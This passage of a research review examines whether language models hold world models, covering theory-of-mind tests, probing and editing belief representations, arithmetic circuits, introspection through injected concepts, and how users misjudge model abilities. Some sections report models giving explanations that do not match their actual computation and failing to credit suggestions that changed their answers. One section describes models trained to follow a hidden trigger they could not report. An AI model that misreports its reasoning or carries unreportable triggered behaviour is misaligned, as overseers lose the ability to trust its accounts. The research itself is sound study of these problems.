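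### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Suppose a person observes an action *A* and infers a mental state *M*, while a model given the same information infers *M′*:

person: f(A) = M

model: f′(A) = M′

Behaviour matches if M = M′, and computation matches if f and f′ are also the same. Hu and colleagues point out that most evidence for theory of mind in models concerns behaviour, while critics use altered stories to argue that the computation is different. Both sides could be right, because behaviour can match when computation doesn't.

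In the mirror test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and touching the dot on its own forehead counts as evidence that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children. Ullman similarly argues, in reply to Kosinski, that researchers have independent reasons to think that children's minds work roughly like their own, but lack those reasons for language models.

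Hu and colleagues also warn about "training away" failures. A company can add published test stories to a model's training data, and the model may then pass them without any change in how it handles new ones. Hu and colleagues recommend using models whose weights are public and fixed. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) also used models with public training data and confirmed that Trott's 12 stories were not in it.

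Altered stories have problems too, since they often add more to keep track of. Written stories can also mislead by what they mention. If Sam stood in front of a transparent bag, its label might hardly matter, but a sentence saying that Sam reads it suggests to a reader that the label matters.

It is hard to tell whether a model performs the same computation as a person because psychologists disagree about what people compute. People may use a theory of how beliefs cause actions, imagine what they would do themselves, or respond directly to cues. A model also doesn't need to match a person's computation to have a world model. It could represent what a character believes and use that to predict the character's actions, but do so quite differently from a person. Research on activations can test more directly whether a model does this.

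### Beliefs in the activations

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes could decode both a character's belief and the true state of the world, so the models tested carried information about both. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes read attention-head activations in two models with about 7 billion parameters.

Testing whether models use a separate representation of belief requires editing their internal states, as with the Othello board. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had to complete a sentence about Anna's belief or about the cup itself. The texts mentioned two colours in random order because a model could otherwise succeed by copying. One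 model with 3 billion parameters answered 94 per cent of questions about nested beliefs correctly when the text mentioned one colour, but only 28 per cent when it mentioned two.

In models with 7 billion parameters, Steele and colleagues found a small part of the activations that held the believed colour. When they replaced it with the corresponding part from a text about another colour, the model's answer changed to that colour. The same part held both beliefs stated in the text and beliefs the model had to infer from what the character saw. In models without instruction training, an edit trained on one kind of belief had 74 to 97 per cent as much effect on the other kind.

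This part of the activations was a general place for storing a colour, though an observer could easily call it "Anna's belief". Editing it also changed the models' answers about the real colour, with 89 to 95 per cent of the effect it had on answers about her belief. Another part, at the end of the question, determined whether the models answered with the believed colour or the real one. Swapping in that part from another text made them answer a question about Anna as if it were about reality, without bringing over the other text's colour. The models therefore used the distinction between belief and reality when selecting a colour, not when storing it.

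Steele and colleagues trained their method to find parts of the activations that change the answer, so it could produce an effect the model doesn't normally rely on. They compared their edits with random ones, tested on new examples, and found that removing the selecting part disrupted ordinary answers. The texts were all short and followed a few templates, so the experiment doesn't show how models track beliefs in a long story or predict actions from them.

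### Photographs and Python

Psychologists use stories about outdated photographs as controls for false-belief stories. For example, if someone photographs a cat in a basket and the cat then moves to a box, the photograph still shows it in the basket. Like a false belief, the photograph no longer matches the world, but it isn't in anyone's mind.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares beliefs, photographs and Python code. In Python, `b = a.copy()` copies a list, so `b` keeps its old values if `a` changes. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too. The researchers replaced the output of each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B with its output on a matched prompt and measured the effect on the answer.

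Attention heads mostly in layers 29 to 35 tracked whether a record differed from the current state of the world, and later heads retrieved the answer. The pattern of effects across heads was similar for all three subjects, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87 for the heads that tracked differences. The researchers then computed how these heads' outputs changed between accurate and outdated photographs, and added that change while the model read stories about beliefs. This shifted the model's answers as much as adding the equivalent change from belief stories. The change from Python code had about three quarters as much effect.

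Transfer in other directions was weaker. On code, edits from beliefs had only 36 per cent of the effect of edits from code itself, and edits from photographs had 39 per cent. Still, the shared mechanism is evidence against the idea that the model merely remembers the plot of the classic Sally–Anne story, because remembering the plot wouldn't help with copied lists.

The results are also evidence that the model does not closely match human computation. A region of the human brain, the right temporoparietal junction, responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found a usable representation of whether a record is out of date, which is enough to solve the classic task. A full model of another mind would also have to cover desires, intentions and how people act on them. The findings do not rule out that the model has further machinery for beliefs.

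### Newer models on new stories

Ullman's results describe a model from early 2023. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new stories based on seven of the eight alterations. They gave half marks for partly correct answers or explanations. The table averages their scores:

| Model | Ten stories with other alterations | Two with objects moved between transparent containers | Two with "on" instead of "in" |
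|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

By 2025, most of the old failures had disappeared, even on stories the models could not have seen. In one story, a flower is moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called it a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look for it on the chest.

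De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the room. That explanation is incomplete because the same models did well with transparent bags. The intended answers may also be less obvious, since Adu might go straight to the chest before noticing the suitcase. Without human scores on the same stories, it is hard to know how much these failures matter.

GPT-5 makes almost no errors on standard false-belief stories. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it assigned about 100 per cent probability to the container where the character had left the object, even though it had been told the object's true location. GPT-4o sometimes assigned 100 per cent to whichever container now stood in the original spot.

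Nested beliefs are harder. A second-order question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, and each additional person raises the order by one. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, found that many supposedly difficult questions have a shortcut. If everyone saw the cake's last move and knows that the others did, its last location answers the question at any order. In one existing benchmark, only 2.5 per cent of fourth-order questions needed a different event for each level of belief. You and colleagues wrote new stories in which every level depends on a different event, with 200 questions at each order. The models answered without written reasoning:

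| Model | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

With reasoning switched on, the four models averaged about 60 per cent on fourth-order questions. In a small pilot, people who couldn't reread the stories scored about 9 per cent on fourth- and fifth-order questions combined, so low scores on these questions don't distinguish models from people.

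At the fourth order, 75 per cent of wrong answers from Gemma 4 and 50 per cent from Qwen3 were correct answers to a shorter question, such as what Amy thinks. For these errors, hiding the paragraph that supported the shorter question usually affected the answer most. The models were using evidence about beliefs, but for the wrong chain of people. You and colleagues then had models record who had seen each event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program worked out the answer from these records. Average accuracy at the fourth order was 70 per cent, compared with 39 per cent when the models reasoned step by step in text. Like the models that did better when given a grid's coordinates, these models could supply much of the necessary information but had trouble combining it.

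### Acting on another player's beliefs

A model that answers questions about beliefs may still fail to act on those beliefs. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy had a profession, and some words were related to one profession or both. If only one copy knows the other's profession, it should choose the word related to that profession, because the other copy cannot do the same.

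Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time, whether both players knew each other's professions or only one did. When only one did, most of the other models succeeded just 20 to 30 per cent of the time, often because the better-informed player did not account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, the best choice was a common word unrelated to either profession. Even Gemini struggled to choose such a word unless prompted to consider what the other player knew.

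In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play a game based on rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned about their opponent to different depths. GPT-5 did better than people. The researchers fitted mathematical models of strategy to the choices of GPT-5 and of human players, and found that GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponent. The fitted strategies are better evidence of what GPT-5 computes than its score is, because two players can win equally often with different strategies. But they still describe only its choices. As with the formulas fitted to the orbit network's predictions, the strategy that fits best may not be what GPT-5 computes.

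## What models can say about sums, pulleys and rules they have learned

Researchers inferred GPT-5's strategy in the rock-paper-scissors game from its choices, but they can also ask a language model how it reached an answer. The reply is evidence about explicit access, because a model has explicit access to a representation only if it can report that representation.

A correct reply can also come from general knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that accurately describes itself as a transformer. The model learned this in training and can repeat it without examining anything inside itself. Lindsey calls a report *grounded* if it depends causally on what it describes, so that changing the thing described would change the report. The map program's line "The towns form a square" was accurate but not grounded.

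Researchers can ask a model about a domain, such as where a city is, or about its own processing, such as how it added two numbers. To have reportable access to a world model, the model only needs to answer questions about the domain. Someone who says that the station is north of the river doesn't need to know how their brain stores the town's layout. In many experiments, researchers ask about processing anyway, because they can then compare the reply with what they find in the activations.

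### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and published the result on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about how language models work internally. They broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that respond to a recognisable property of the text, and mapped how these features influence one another.

Claude computes the sum along two paths. In one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which uses only the last digits, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. Neither path carries a 1 to the tens column.

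When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features, so Claude hadn't switched to the schoolbook method. They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. Training adjusted its calculations until its sums came out right, but it learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, so nothing forced the explanation to match the calculation.

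The explanation was partly true, since Claude did look up 6 and 9 in a memorised table of single-digit sums, as many people do. The question "how did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, and the schoolbook method is a good justification for 95. One conversation can't show how often such mismatches occur. But an observer who believed Claude's account would think it used a procedure that works for numbers of any length, and the two paths give no reason to expect that Claude can add numbers of any length.

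The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one list of references, Claude had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude therefore uses its small addition table in very different contexts, although its training text presumably included all of them. Claude's explanation left out the path for rough sizes.

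### Rules of thumb for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a less tidy method in four open models, including two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find the neurons that affected the answer, they replaced one neuron's activation with its value from another problem and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce correct answers.

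Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but a combination can. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results that end in 8. Together they leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule favouring results below 165 would leave only 158.

 

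Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, a larger drop than on other problems. They call Llama's method a "bag of heuristics", the term that Nanda's students used for Othello-GPT. On the problems that Llama got wrong, the applicable neurons gave the right answer slightly less support, even though there were more of them on average.

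The researchers chose the categories of rules themselves, and warn that people tend to impose their own concepts on models. All four models also treat a number such as 226 as one token. A model with a separate token for each digit might learn something closer to column addition.

Nikankin and colleagues' findings suggest why it would be hard for models to explain their method accurately, though the researchers didn't ask them to. An accurate explanation would have to list many overlapping rules of thumb, and models have no textbook account of such a method to imitate.

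### Pulleys with loose parts

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, borrowed a test from research on how people reason about machines. They showed models diagrams of pulley systems and asked about mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system multiplies the force of a pull. The models' exact estimates were only slightly better than chance, but they correlated with the true values. The estimates depended on the number of ropes and pulleys but not on irrelevant details, namely rope thickness and ceiling height.

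In a second study, the models compared a working system with a fake one whose parts weren't connected. Nothing in the question indicated that one system couldn't work. The models chose the connected system as the one with the greater mechanical advantage 84 per cent of the time on average, but their explanations treated both systems as connected and justified the choice with details such as the number of supporting ropes.

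Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models may have world models that are "conceptually uncoupled" from the reasoning they write out. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the 84 per cent is good evidence that the models distinguish the two diagrams, but it is weaker evidence that they have a model of forces. Connected pulleys look like the diagrams in textbooks, so a preference for familiar arrangements could produce the same choices. The study also inferred the models' internal structure from their outputs alone.

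The models may also be able to report more than their explanations show. Asking which system has the greater advantage implies that both have one, and a model may answer on that assumption. Asking whether each system could lift a weight would directly test whether the models can report the missing connection.

### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) found that a model can state a fact that no single training example contains. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about real cities under invented names, such as the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, and the other renamed cities were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

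One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another known city usually narrows this to two points, and a third distance determines which one is right. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away to rule out easy clues, and they added noise so that the distances wouldn't match figures the model had memorised. They trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with about 5,000 examples per hidden city.

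When asked which city the codename stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for choosing at random among the five hidden cities. They also assigned a probability of 57 per cent to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They wrote out no reasoning, and their fine-tuning data contained no questions about names, countries or food. The models could therefore use and report the location they had learned, though not reliably.

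The models apparently worked out the city during training, not when they answered. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed.

Other tasks gave similar results. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write its definition, even for x + 883, but struggled with more complicated ones. Models trained on individual coin flips gave poor absolute estimates of a coin's bias. Still, models trained on a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads assigned a higher probability to "0.8" than models trained on a coin with a 0.7 chance, and this difference correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5. In the hardest task, the data mixed two functions without naming either, and the models identified the pair only somewhat better than the baseline.

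GPT-3.5 had an advantage over the network that predicted orbits but not forces, because it had already read about Paris and only had to connect a new name to something it knew. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found support for this explanation in Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a single vector, which they added to the activations for the codename. On the tasks with cities and functions, this worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that the vector moves the codename towards a concept the model already has, which the rest of the model can then use.

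Their results also show that a model's ability to report what it has learned can depend on which layers are fine-tuned. Fine-tuning all of Gemma's layers left it almost unable to identify the cities or functions, while fine-tuning one well-chosen layer on the same data worked better.

### Describing a trained habit

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. According to Wang and colleagues, Betley's team trained models to choose consistently between a risky and a safe option in invented scenarios, without labelling which was which. In some circumstances, a model trained to take risks then described itself as risky.

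Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma and again found that one added vector could produce both the choices and the self-description. In a model trained to play safe, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and terms for "reduce" in several languages. The self-description therefore depends on whatever drives the choices. But a vector that promotes the idea of caution might make a model mention caution regardless of the question, so a good control is to ask the same model about someone else's habits.

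A model can also follow a rule that it can't report. In another version, the models learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Gemma followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but it was worse at reporting that it had a trigger than before training. Wang and colleagues note that Betley's models did better on this test.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. General knowledge about language models can't easily explain this advantage. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could predict its answer by running through the situation, without representing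 anything about itself.

### Planting a concept

In experiments at Anthropic, first released in 2025, Lindsey tested what a model notices when a known concept is put into its activations. To get a vector for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The vector was added to the activations while the model processed the question and replied.

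A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. Without the first condition, a model could infer the injection from its own text, for example from repeated mentions of bread. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect one.

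Injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, so Lindsey also injected concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was no. The rate of "yes" answers didn't rise. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors less often than concepts, detecting only 9 out of 100 even at a much greater strength.

The model failed most trials. With "ocean" injected, it once denied having an injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The explanation in the prompt also helped a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

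Another experiment tested a model's report about its own intentions. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Opus accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer depended on the earlier activations.

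### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Both models detected injections without false alarms, but often named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should be related to the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the right concept mainly because the injected vector pushes them to talk about it.

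*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this conclusion. It finds that in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, detecting an injection and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. Detection depends on features that normally promote the answer "no". An injection activates earlier features that suppress these "no" features. The model had no such mechanism before it was trained as a chatbot.

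| Model | Detected the injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | not reported separately | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
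| The same Gemma, refusals suppressed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama are the highest from any layer, and the studies differ in their prompts and scoring. The last two rows show that a model can detect more than it reports. Chatbots learn to deny having thoughts, and when Macar and colleagues removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma reported six times as many injections.

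Researchers still dispute whether a model's "yes" means that it has detected something. Lederman and Mahowald found that in many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even in a layer where it did better on questions about itself, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a study of small open models, used control questions and attributes the whole effect to a general shift towards "yes". *Latent Introspection* (2026) found almost no shift on easy control questions, but a shift of up to 25.8 points on confusing ones, compared with at most 39.1 points on questions about injection.

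Singh and colleagues object that "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often misclassified these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold could also detect injections without representing its own state in any interesting sense.

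They found a similar problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label.

Singh and colleagues' standard requires a model to represent its own representations, which is more than access to a world model requires. A model could report a chess position correctly because of its internal board without knowing that it has one. For judging access, the failure to name the injected concept is more serious than the failure to tell an injection from an odd prompt, because reporting a position means stating what it is.

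### Ten possible positions

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test that a model can't pass just by tending to say "yes". The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers either inject a concept at one of them or leave the activations alone, and the model must give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They score only the first token of the reply, so the model can't use what it has already written as a clue.

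Averaged over six kinds of labels, the three models tested found the right position 44 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. These rates are probably higher than they would be for typical concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance, and putting the concept's name in the text without injecting anything did little to improve accuracy. False alarms varied widely. With one set of shuffled labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of unaltered trials.

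Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. One affects whether the model reports any position, and the other helps select the position. When they redirected the second group's attention to another word, the models most often reported that word instead. This is strong evidence that the reports depend on internal signals. But reporting where a change occurred is a much more limited ability than describing the content of a representation the model formed itself.

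### Which information shaped the answer

People usually have more practical questions, such as whether a chatbot agrees with them only because they suggested the answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested this by removing the suggestion. Suppose a user suggests that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. The researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model says "Sydney" at most once, and as making no difference if it says "Sydney" at least three times.

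Each reply had to end with a line naming any information the answer relied on, or "none". A model that always credits the user would catch every influential suggestion, so the researchers used

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

The table shows some of the results on 1,708 questions. CREDIT is the researchers' training method. Always crediting the user, never crediting the user, and guessing each score 0.50.

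| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| The same Qwen3 after CREDIT | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

None of the eleven leading models scored above 0.66. Most of them rarely reported that a suggestion had changed their answer, although suggestions also rarely changed the newest models' answers.

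For CREDIT, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own answers and corrected only the final line, using the results of the removal test. On separate test questions, the small Qwen's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Training with shuffled labels left it at 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. When trained to acknowledge the influence in its written reasoning, the model scored 0.74 there but 0.50 in the final answer, so this training didn't help the user either.

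A much simpler rule, crediting the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion, also does well. It scores between 0.76 and 0.89 because models seldom adopt a wrong answer on their own. The rule is useless in the harder cases, where the answer and the suggestion agree, but CREDIT still raised Qwen's score on them from 0.49 to 0.77. The improvement carried over to some kinds of information absent from the training, such as a user's claim to be a professor, but hardly at all to notes in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot.

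Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models introspect. A model could learn, as an outside observer could, that it tends to follow suggestions on certain kinds of questions. The removal test measures only whether the answer changes, so a suggestion that strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence, even if the model used it internally.

### What a convincing test needs

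A convincing test of reportable access would change a representation while keeping the text the same, then check whether the model's statements follow the new content. It should also check the behaviour that the representation supports. The hidden cities offer a way to do this. Suppose a model has learned about City 50337 only from distances, and researchers edit the activations for that name to fit Tokyo instead of Paris:

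| Distances after the edit fit | City named after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Tokyo | one representation supports both the distances and the report |
| Tokyo | Paris | the model uses the location, but the report has another source |
| Paris | Tokyo | the edit changed what the model says, not the location it uses |
| Paris | Paris | the edit missed the representation, or the representation is inert |

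The first result would still need controls. The model's answers about other cities should stay the same, because an edit that simply made it talk about Tokyo would change those too. Random edits of the same size should not produce the new name. An observer who sees only the prompt should be unable to predict the report, and the researchers should score the report before the model can draw conclusions from its own output.

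Wang and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test, because a vector trained only to predict distances also let Gemma identify the city. A natural next step would be to swap the vectors of two codenames. For a larger structure, such as a board or a street map, the test should include questions about many parts, since a model might report one square correctly but be unable to report the rest.

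## How people judge a model's abilities from what they have seen

Swapping the vectors of two codenames requires access to a model's activations, but most chatbot users see only the model's replies. They watch it answer a few questions and guess how well it would answer others. Researchers have studied these guesses and found that people both overestimate and underestimate what models can do.

### Predicting one answer from another

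In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how a person's belief about a model's answer to one question changes after they see its answer to another. They call this the *human generalization function*. Survey respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections.

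For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers used a program to look for pairs where a change was likely. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict from the text of two questions whether people would revise their estimate. Given one pair that changed most people's minds and one that didn't, it picked out the first 81 per cent of the time. A method that used only whether the answer people saw was right did so 60 per cent of the time. BERT also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent).

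People sometimes generalised wrongly. In one question, several footballers swap positions and the model has to say where one of them ends up. When people saw a correct answer, they became more confident that the model would get an almost identical question right, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 got it wrong.

### Why a stronger model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. With ten questions of each type, the results might be:

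| Questions | First model, correct | User trusts first model? | Second model, correct | User trusts second model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 | yes | 10 | yes |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 | no | 0 | yes |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 | no | 10 | yes |

The user realises that the first model can do only arithmetic, but assumes that the second can do all mathematics. The first model answers all ten of its questions correctly, while the second gets only 20 out of 30 right. Whether the user is worse off with the second model depends on how bad a mistake is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the first model scores 10 and the second 20 − 10*c*, so the second is the worse choice only if *c* is greater than 1.

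To compare real models, the researchers set *y* to 1 if a model answered a question correctly and 0 if it didn't. They used BERT to estimate *b*, the probability that a person would give to a correct answer after seeing the model answer one other question. The score for each question is

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The first part rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A larger α means that mistakes matter more. Someone with a given α should trust the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent for α = 1 and 99 per cent for α = 99. The table gives average scores for three of the eight models, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

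| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50 per cent threshold and worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

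The reversal is very small. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that, on the questions it got wrong, people would have put its chance of being right at about 63 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for Alpaca. GPT-4 also gave far fewer wrong answers. The score measures misplaced confidence, not how often a model would be right on the questions people chose to give it. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism in the calculus example but doesn't show that GPT-4 was worse in practice.

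### Expecting abilities to come together

The user in the calculus example assumes that someone who can do the harder kind of mathematics can also do the easier kind, which is usually true of people. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People also overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which people judged how difficult tasks would be for a language model by how difficult they are for people.

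People also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI assistance to save 68.5 seconds per task, but it saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no measurable time on easy ones.

A mistaken belief about a model doesn't always lead to a mistaken decision. If people judge AI by human standards, errors on easy tasks should reduce their reliance on it more than errors on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that whether a tool failed on easy or hard tasks changed how well people expected it to perform, but didn't significantly change how much they relied on it. The researchers measured reliance by how much participants bid to use the tool, and suggest that this method may have hidden an effect.

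### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

A language model's token probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information reaches users. Their 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and didn't show to the participants.

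They used AUC to measure how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher confidence. For example, if someone gives two right answers 90 and 60 per cent, and two wrong answers 70 and 50 per cent, the right answer has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

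The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' own confidence, but only about 0.59 to 0.60 for participants who read the models' ordinary explanations. Participants were also too confident about the multiple-choice answers. The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence, because the researchers included many on which the models were unsure, and the two models tested on multiple choice got only 50 and 55 per cent right. But AUC depends only on which answers get higher ratings, so general overconfidence can't explain the participants' low AUC.

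In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Some were long, some were short, and some gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. This difference is too small to show that long explanations made their judgement worse.

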